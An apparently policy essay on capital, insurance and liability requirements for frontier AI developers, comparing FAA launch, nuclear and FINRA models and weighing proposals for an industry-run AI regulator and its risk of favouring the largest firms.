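Rockets suit this method well because the FAA knows how much fuel a rocket carries, where it should fly and how many people live below. People still disagree about the calculation. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) quotes a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the FAA periodically reassess its method and assumptions. An advisory committee's report to the FAA recommends counting only losses with at least a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and continuing to value each casualty at $3 million.

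That change of threshold could greatly reduce the insurance an operator needs. Suppose a launch has a one in 5 million chance of causing $400 million of damage and a one in 500,000 chance of causing $40 million. The operator needs $400 million of insurance under the current threshold and would need $40 million under the proposed one, although the risk would be the same.

No test of an AI model can measure chances this small. A developer would have to observe about 30 million independent, realistic uses without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance per use was below one in ten million. The result would also hold only as long as people used the model in the same ways and connected it to the same systems, which a criminal who stole it would not do.

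AI also changes faster than insurers can collect data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so at that rate it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The FAA can take up to 90 days to determine a launch's maximum probable loss, and by then an AI developer might have a noticeably more capable model. The report has more than thirty contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, not all of whom endorse every claim. It suggests that insurers rely less on past losses and more on tests of how a system performs, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's network. It also calls for insurers and governments to model possible AI catastrophes.

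Insurers have a mixed record with new kinds of catastrophe. Trout compared four cases and found that insurers priced nuclear accidents fairly well, because they knew what could go wrong even if they did not know how often it would. But they had not thought to price terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which they suffered ruinous losses and withdrew. Once they had recognised the risk, even very uncertain models helped them to manage it. This is a good reason for a regulator to publish a list of AI disasters that developers must plan for, such as the theft of a model or an attack on a power grid, even if nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are.

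Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes asking experts for the probabilities. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for the efficiency of the method. A yearly survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would set the fee. To encourage honesty, experts would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. For example, if 30% of experts rated a danger as high when respondents had expected only 10% to do so, those who gave that rating would earn a bonus. The government could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee, so that developers would gain nothing by playing down the risk.

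The method should draw out what experts privately believe, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The three developers in the illustration would at least pay the same fee if they trained equally dangerous models with the same computing power.

A regulator probably doesn't need a figure as exact as the FAA's. It could sort models into a few classes by testing them for dangerous capabilities and set an amount for each class, as the NRC does for the smallest reactors. It could then require the higher of that amount and one based on the firm's size. Financial regulators already combine tests this way. If the amount for the most dangerous class were $500 million, small and middle developers with models in that class would need $500 million under the three-step schedule, and the largest would need $1 billion.

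The amount of insurance available may determine how much developers must carry, whatever the estimate of possible harm. The launch rules never require more coverage than insurers will sell, and specialist insurers offer AI customers at most $50 million. An AI licensing rule that copied the launch rules exactly would therefore require no more than $50 million from any developer, however dangerous its model. That would pay for 5% of the damage from a $1 billion disaster.

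### Ways to admit a small developer

If the law requires $500 million for the most dangerous class, the developer with $20 million in revenue probably couldn't self-insure to train such a model. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10% of the cover each year for this kind of risk, if they offer it at all. That would be over $50 million a year, more than two and a half times the developer's revenue. The developer with $60 billion could easily afford the same premium.

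A larger firm could sponsor a developer by promising to pay if the developer could not. Futures commission merchants already guarantee introducing brokers in this way. The Price-Anderson Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, also allows "private contractual indemnities" to count towards a nuclear operator's first layer of financial protection, so another company's promise to pay can replace insurance if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts it.

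A sponsor with $500 million at stake has a reason to supervise the developer. If a disaster that would cost the sponsor the full amount has a 1% chance of happening each year, the sponsor's expected loss is $5 million a year. A $2 million precaution that halved the chance would save the sponsor $2.5 million a year, so it would insist on the precaution and might pay for it. It would also have to charge the developer at least $2.5 million a year for the remaining risk. Together, the fee and the precaution would take more than a fifth of the developer's revenue, a heavy cost that investors might still bear.

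The most likely sponsors are cloud providers and large AI companies, some of which would compete with the developer. A sponsor could use its inspections to learn the developer's methods, or threaten to withdraw when the developer was about to release a better model. The regulator could bar the inspectors from sharing what they learn with the sponsor's researchers. It should also require much more notice of withdrawal than the 30 days that a futures merchant must give, because a developer that loses its sponsor still has a dangerous model on its computers. The sponsor could remain responsible until the developer had found a replacement or deleted the model.

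The regulator would also have to deduct each guarantee from the capital that the sponsor counts towards its own requirement. A company that sponsored ten developers would have promised $5 billion. It would probably never have to pay out on all ten guarantees at once if the developers' models had nothing in common, but if all ten had adapted the same published model, a flaw in that model could cause disasters that trigger every guarantee.

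Developers could instead insure one another through a mutual. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) finds that most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Members understand the risks, lose money when another member is careless, and can put pressure on the careless one. The paper's main example is again nuclear power. Members of one nuclear mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once took warnings that a utility's managers had ignored to its board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

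A mutual would have trouble dividing the cost among AI developers. If the three developers in the illustration shared a $500 million loss equally, each would owe $167 million, more than eight times the smallest firm's revenue. If they shared it in proportion to revenue, the smallest would owe about $165,000, the middle one $5 million and the largest $495 million. The largest developer would in effect insure the other two and would want a say in what they did. The nuclear industry can divide a loss equally because it has 95 fairly similar reactors, whereas there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

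Another option is a restricted licence with a low financial requirement. The developer might hold only $5 million but accept limits on its computing power, the dangerous functions it offers and the number of customers it serves. It would also have to keep the model's weights private. Small nuclear reactors get a lower requirement on similar terms, because the amount depends on the power their licence allows. The protection is not really lower if the limits reduce the possible harm by as much as the licence reduces the money held.

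That condition is harder to meet for AI. An inspector can check the physical design of a reactor licensed for one megawatt, but a model may turn out to be more capable than its developer predicted. If that happens, the licence would have to require the developer to stop, secure the model and find more cover before going on. Limits on customers also don't prevent theft, so even a restricted developer with a very dangerous model would need strong security and enough money to maintain it.

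A phase-in would leave victims less exposed if the regulator tied each increase in the requirement to a more dangerous step instead of a date. A company that stores nuclear fuel at a new reactor needs only $1 million of cover until it gets its operating licence, when the full requirement applies. An AI developer could provide $5 million before training and the rest before using the model outside an isolated test. The first amount would have to be larger if the model could do serious damage by escaping from the test.

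### Making the industry pay together

Trout's 2024 proposal, modeled on nuclear liability, covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable for the harm, whether or not it had been careless, up to a cap set by law, and would have to carry insurance up to that cap. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium gives them a definite yearly cost instead of an uncertain one they can ignore.

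The cap is meant to keep the risk insurable. Trout suggests that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But even $200 billion of cover would cost $440 million a year at the rate nuclear operators pay, which is 22 times the smallest developer's revenue. A 10% premium would be $20 billion, a third of the largest developer's revenue. Insurers also lack the capacity to sell such policies. Trout expects them to pool their resources and proposes that the government take on the risks that remain uninsurable.

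In his later article, however, Trout warned that if the law required only about $100 million of cover from many AI companies and let insurers exclude many kinds of loss, insurers would compete for customers and make little effort to understand the risk. The largest developers would meet the requirement through insurers they owned. Small developers would pay for policies that did little to prevent a catastrophe.

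*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of coverage as an alternative to licensing. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. The paper draws on the nuclear system, but its pool would cover different losses. Nuclear operators share only losses beyond the first $500 million, which are very rare. Sharing recurring losses seems less wise, because these are the losses a developer can most easily prevent and an insurer can most easily charge it for. If the middle developer caused $10 million of ordinary damage every year and the pool divided the cost in proportion to revenue, that developer would pay about $100,000 a year.

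Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it caused, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would owe a share in proportion to its own riskiness, under a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal is modeled on the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. Friedman hopes that developers would watch one another, share safety tools and form mutual insurers. He notes that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutual insurers even though they compete for clients.

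Suppose the smallest developer caused $1 billion of harm and had $50 million in assets. If the other two shared the remaining $950 million in proportion to revenue, the middle developer would owe about $9 million and the largest about $941 million. If the largest developer caused a disaster it could not pay for, the excess would probably bankrupt the other two. Friedman's article sets no limit on a firm's share, and a small developer would need a limit like the nuclear industry's, which is $158 million per reactor.

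Careful firms would have to pay for careless ones, which might then take even less care. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that the others would pay only after the developer that caused the disaster had spent everything it had, so that developer would have as much to lose as before. He would consider exceptions, for example if a developer's collapse would interrupt important safety research, and suggests that the others could then lend it the money. He also argues that the problem already exists, because when a developer can't pay for a disaster today, the victims bear the cost. The victims have no way to supervise the developer, but other AI companies might.

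This answers the second part of the objection better than the first. A developer with $50 million in assets would be no more careless than before, but it would have no new reason of its own to be careful, so any improvement would have to come from pressure by its competitors. The careful firm would still have to pay, and if the formula were based on computing power and revenue, it could reduce its share only by becoming smaller. Including safety inspection results in the formula would help.

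The careful firm would also have less control than a sponsor. A sponsor chooses which developer to back and can refuse if it dislikes what its inspectors find. Under shared residual liability, a careful developer has to back every competitor the government licenses. It could fairly ask for some influence over who gets a licence, but it would then be helping to decide whether its competitors may enter the market.

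## Who would run the licence, and would it favour the largest developers?

Developers that had to pay for one another's disasters would want a say in who gets a licence. American stockbrokers already have such a say through FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees them under the SEC's supervision. In 2026 Google, the head of its DeepMind laboratory and the Treasury secretary all backed something similar for frontier AI. Their plans concern testing and safety standards, and no published account of them includes a capital requirement. If Congress added one, an industry body could check developers' accounts. But a government agency should set the amounts and decide when a developer must stop, because the body's other members could gain from a rival's failure.

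### How FINRA works

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) summarises. Its examiners also inspect member firms' books, including their net capital. Membership works much like a licence, because most brokers that deal with the public must belong and a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close. Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

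FINRA is funded by its more than 3,200 member firms. The main yearly fee is a flat amount on a firm's first $1 million of revenue and a percentage of anything above that. Firms also pay a charge for each person they register. The board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. The by-laws reserve three of the industry seats for firms with up to 150 registered staff, one for mid-sized firms, three for firms with 500 or more, and the rest for particular lines of business. Small firms therefore have as many reserved seats as the largest firms, although each small firm is a tiny part of the market.

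The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them. A firm that FINRA penalises can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case, and FINRA changed its rules. An industry body for AI would probably face the same objection if it tried to close a developer on its own authority. In an emergency, a government agency would have to order the closure.

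FINRA also has little experience of vetting products before release, which would be the AI body's main task. It oversees firms but rarely vets a particular investment before anyone can sell it, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. The AI body would have to test each frontier model.

### From Google's paper to a voluntary accord

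Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. The threshold would at first be 10^26 operations, but Google considers computing power a poor measure of risk and wants to replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

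In the early years, independent auditors would check annually whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore pass with undemanding safeguards, as long as its framework covered the required topics. Before a major release, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits against common standards would come later. Developers could correct problems before the auditor finished its report, which would go to the FARO confidentially.

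*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body that would test models itself, with help from government agencies and national laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would make the review a licence for each model. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

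Hassabis would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores instead of computing power. The developer in the earlier example, which trained a highly capable model with only 3 × 10^25 operations, would fall below Google's initial threshold but could meet this one. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, with a majority of independent board members.

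Other heads of AI companies wanted different arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, as the FAA can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman praised Hassabis's plan but proposed an American-led international forum that would certify both countries and companies.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, which Claims Journal carried, left open who would pay for the regulator, what it would test and what the SEC would do. Congress could choose a different supervisor for AI. The CFTC supervises the National Futures Association, and another federal commission supervises the body that sets reliability standards for the power grid, although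 Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

The plan lost momentum in August. Officials briefed President Trump and several developers on it mid-month. In the following days, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump he opposed it, according to a Politico report that Mint relays. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order that circulated inside the administration and went no further. By September, according to The Next Web, officials were choosing between a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

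Trump and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to read the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nobody has created an industry regulator that could stop a developer from releasing a model.

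### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, before Google did, wrote the most detailed plan for such a regulator. His *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) would make every American developer with a model trained using 10^26 or more operations a member. The supervising agency could also designate as a member any company that had clearly arranged its affairs to avoid membership. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer directly to the agency.

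| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Developers above 10^26 operations, until a test of capability is ready | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | American developers above 10^26 operations |
| Board | Independent and industry members | Independent majority | Two or three more independent than industry members |
| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Compute providers, which pass on the cost |
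| Supervisor | For example Commerce, Treasury or Energy | A federal body | A new agency within Commerce |
| Capital requirement | None | None | None |

Thomas wants the agency, not the members, to control the membership threshold, because incumbents would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Members would elect the industry's representatives instead of each having a seat, which would make it harder for a single company to push through rules that helped only itself. He wants the threshold to include start-ups that develop new models, so that the rules take account of their interests. However, unlike FINRA, his proposal does not reserve seats for small firms, and a few large developers with similar interests might win most of the seats.

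New independent members would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members. The rule is meant to select people both sides respect, but it also gives developers a veto. On a board with seven industry and nine independent members, the industry would need two independent votes to win a decision, but four industry members could block any candidate for an independent seat they considered too strict. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a similar worry about FINRA in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), where changing conflicts of interest among public members can draw the board away from the public's priorities.

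Thomas also expects an industry body to do as little as it can unless pressed. Under his plan, the agency could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The body's staff would examine developers throughout each model's life, even if the developer used the model only internally. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the agency.

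A charge on computing power would pay for the regulator. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million a year. A charge of 0.1% would raise that much if customers spent $200 billion a year on computing power. A start-up that rented $450 million of it would pay $450,000, the same share of its spending as a large developer. The charge would also have to cover the computing power that companies such as Google supply to themselves. Otherwise, start-ups that rent would help fund the regulator while some of their largest competitors paid much less.

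### An industry body or a government agency

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages by letting it pay engineers $1 million, funding it from a charge on industry and exempting it from slow rulemaking procedures. He argues that Congress never does this for agencies, but has repeatedly set up self-regulatory organisations with these features. He also expects a private board to be more independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the members of Thomas's board.

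The president would still control the supervising agency, which could veto new board members and rewrite rules. Developers might use that control by lobbying the president over appointments. Mint reported that Zuckerberg urged Trump on a call to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach, and did not ask him to drop the plan.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it has the SEC behind it and enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. An AI body would have no comparable laws to enforce. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's support. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a similar lesson in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*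 (2026), and would give self-regulatory organisations only a narrow role.

Nguyen and colleagues would let companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the people who decide what counts as safe. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, a comparison Weil also made in his argument for insurance. They would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome result.

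The argument for a private body is strongest for testing models, because the necessary experts are scarce and expensive, and much weaker for a financial requirement. Accountants who can check a developer's cash and debts do not cost $1 million a year, and the SEC and New York's Department of Financial Services already employ people who do this work. The SEC's lack of technical knowledge, which Thomas counts against it as a supervisor, matters little for reading accounts. Congress could therefore leave testing to an industry-funded body and give the financial requirement to a financial regulator, which would share information with that body.

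### Would the rules keep small developers out?

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns its regulator to its own advantage. The argument that this would happen in AI has four steps:

1. Large developers have the experts, and often the board seats, to shape the rules.
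2. They prefer rules that match what they already do.
3. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for every developer, so it weighs more heavily on a small one.
4. Fewer new developers enter, and the large ones face less competition.

Thomas sees an advantage in having developers help write the rules, because their inside knowledge would let them do it faster and more expertly than a government agency could. However, the risk of capture is greater than at FINRA because there are so few leading developers. No single broker can easily dominate FINRA's 3,200 members, but the Washington Examiner article points out that an AI body might begin with only a handful. The article proposes that the law expire after five years unless Congress renews it, so that the body would have to show it had not become a cartel.

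Some evidence suggests that developers prefer familiar rules. Google's paper offers Google DeepMind's safety framework as an example that common standards could build on. Tech Policy Press argues that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A company might sincerely believe that its methods are the best available, but a competitor with different methods would still have to change them.

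However, large developers do not all want the same thing. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan, while Zuckerberg opposed it and argued that delaying a release by even a month would put American leadership at risk. Meta is also an incumbent, so his opposition suggests that such a body would not simply protect incumbents. Zuckerberg may have expected the rules to help his rivals more than Meta, which would fit Thomas's view that different rules suit different developers. Thomas thinks these differences would help enforcement, since some member would always want the body to enforce a rule that another found inconvenient.

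The cost to small developers is harder to judge because nobody appears to have published figures on what frontier developers spend to comply with AI laws. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until 2027, so any spending on them so far could only be for preparation. California's law and the EU AI Act offer a better chance to collect figures. California and the EU could ask developers to report how many staff they assign to compliance and what they pay outside auditors.

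If compliance took ten specialists, at Thomas's figure of $1 million each, and $5 million of outside audits, it would cost $15 million a year. That would be 0.025% of revenue for the developer with $60 billion a year. It would add 3.3% to the spending of a start-up that spent $450 million in a year to train its first frontier model, and 30% to the spending of the developer that reached almost the same capability on about $50 million a year.

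Thomas responds to the capture argument by saying that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of frontier-scale computing. In the illustration, this is true for the start-up that spends $450 million, which could probably raise another $15 million, but not for the cheaper developer. Thomas's own threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude the cheaper developer, but he wants the agency to replace it with a capability test, which might include that developer. Such a test would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also make the burden on small developers a more serious problem.

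A delay can cost a small firm more than the paperwork does. If a start-up has $50 million left when it finishes a model and spends $15 million a month, it will spend nearly a third of its money during a 30-day review, before it can sell anything. A large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by testing small developers' models first and promising an answer by a fixed date.

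The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, as Hassabis would for developers whose models are below the frontier. This works well only when a small firm's model is also less dangerous. The regulator could instead keep the same tests for equally dangerous models and pay for small developers' tests. Thomas proposes testing open-weight models at public expense, and Congress could extend that to small developers at little cost, because there would be few of them.

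A financial requirement would give incumbents another way to keep competitors out. If an industry body could choose the amount, its members might raise it beyond what safety justified, just as the main clearing house for interest-rate swaps once required $5 billion of capital of its members. The agency that controls the membership threshold should therefore also set the amount, and it should publish its calculation so that a small developer could challenge a figure based more on limiting competition than on possible harm.

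### Checking that the money is still there

To make sure a developer kept its capital after getting a licence, the regulator would need accounts at least monthly, with a forecast of the next few months, as well as a full audit every year. It should confirm cash balances directly with the developer's bank. If the developer relied on insurance or a sponsor, the insurer or sponsor should have to warn the regulator well before the cover ended.

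The accounts would also have to include payments the developer could not avoid. If a developer has $200 million in cash but owes a cloud provider $150 million next month, it will soon have $50 million, which would be below a $100 million floor. Long contracts for computing power make this a common problem, and Anthropic's reported commitments show how large such contracts can be.

Financial regulators set an early-warning level above the minimum so that they learn of trouble in time to act. For the largest brokers, the SEC's warning level is 20% above the minimum. This margin would be too small for many AI developers. A start-up that spends $450 million a year, or $37.5 million a month, would fall from $120 million to a $100 million minimum in about 16 days.

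A better warning level would depend on how quickly the developer spends. If the regulator wanted three months' notice, it would set this start-up's warning level at about $213 million, which is the floor plus three months of spending. The start-up would reach that level less than eight months after raising its $500 million. It could then try to raise more money, or lower its monthly spending by reducing the size of the training run.

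### When a developer falls below its floor

A futures merchant that falls short of its minimum must normally stop business at once and transfer its customers' accounts. An AI developer's customers may need much longer to move. For example, a hospital that has built its records system around one model has to test another before it can switch. The regulator should therefore first stop the developer from taking on new risks, and end existing services later. For the start-up in the example, whose closure would cost $30 million, the stages might be as follows (the amounts are again illustrative).

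| Money left | What the regulator would do | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $213 million | Ask for weekly accounts and a plan to raise money, and forbid payments to owners | Train and release models as before |
| Less than $100 million | Suspend permission for new training runs, releases and riskier internal uses | Serve existing customers, protect its models and look for investors |
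| $30 million | Order the developer to close | Help customers move, then transfer or delete its models |

The developer would have to keep the last $30 million in a separate account that creditors could not claim. Otherwise, a cloud provider or bank might take the money to cover unpaid bills, and the staff who guarded the models would leave when their pay stopped. The regulator would also need to know in advance who held the passwords and encryption keys, and the developer should have to practise handing them over.

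Ordinary bankruptcy procedures are badly suited to a dangerous model. The managers or a court-appointed trustee would normally try to sell the weights for the best price to repay creditors, but the highest bidder might be unlicensed or have poor security. A licensing law could restrict the sale to developers licensed for models of that kind. Until the sale, an approved custodian, perhaps a national laboratory, could hold the weights and let existing customers keep using the model. Any AI agents still working inside the company would have to stop unless the custodian could supervise them.

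If no suitable buyer appeared, the regulator could order the custodian to delete the weights. Creditors would lose what might be the developer's most valuable asset, so lenders would charge more for loans secured on it. The law should state this possibility from the beginning, so that lenders can take it into account and have less ground to complain later. These powers would help little if the developer had already published the weights, though the remaining money could still pay for victims' claims and warnings to users.

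The most likely buyers would be the large developers, which would also have seats on an industry body. They might press for a competitor's suspension and then buy its models cheaply. Board members with ties to a potential buyer should therefore take no part in decisions about a failing developer. The supervising agency should make the final decision, and it should prefer a buyer outside the few largest firms if one can meet the same safety and financial conditions.
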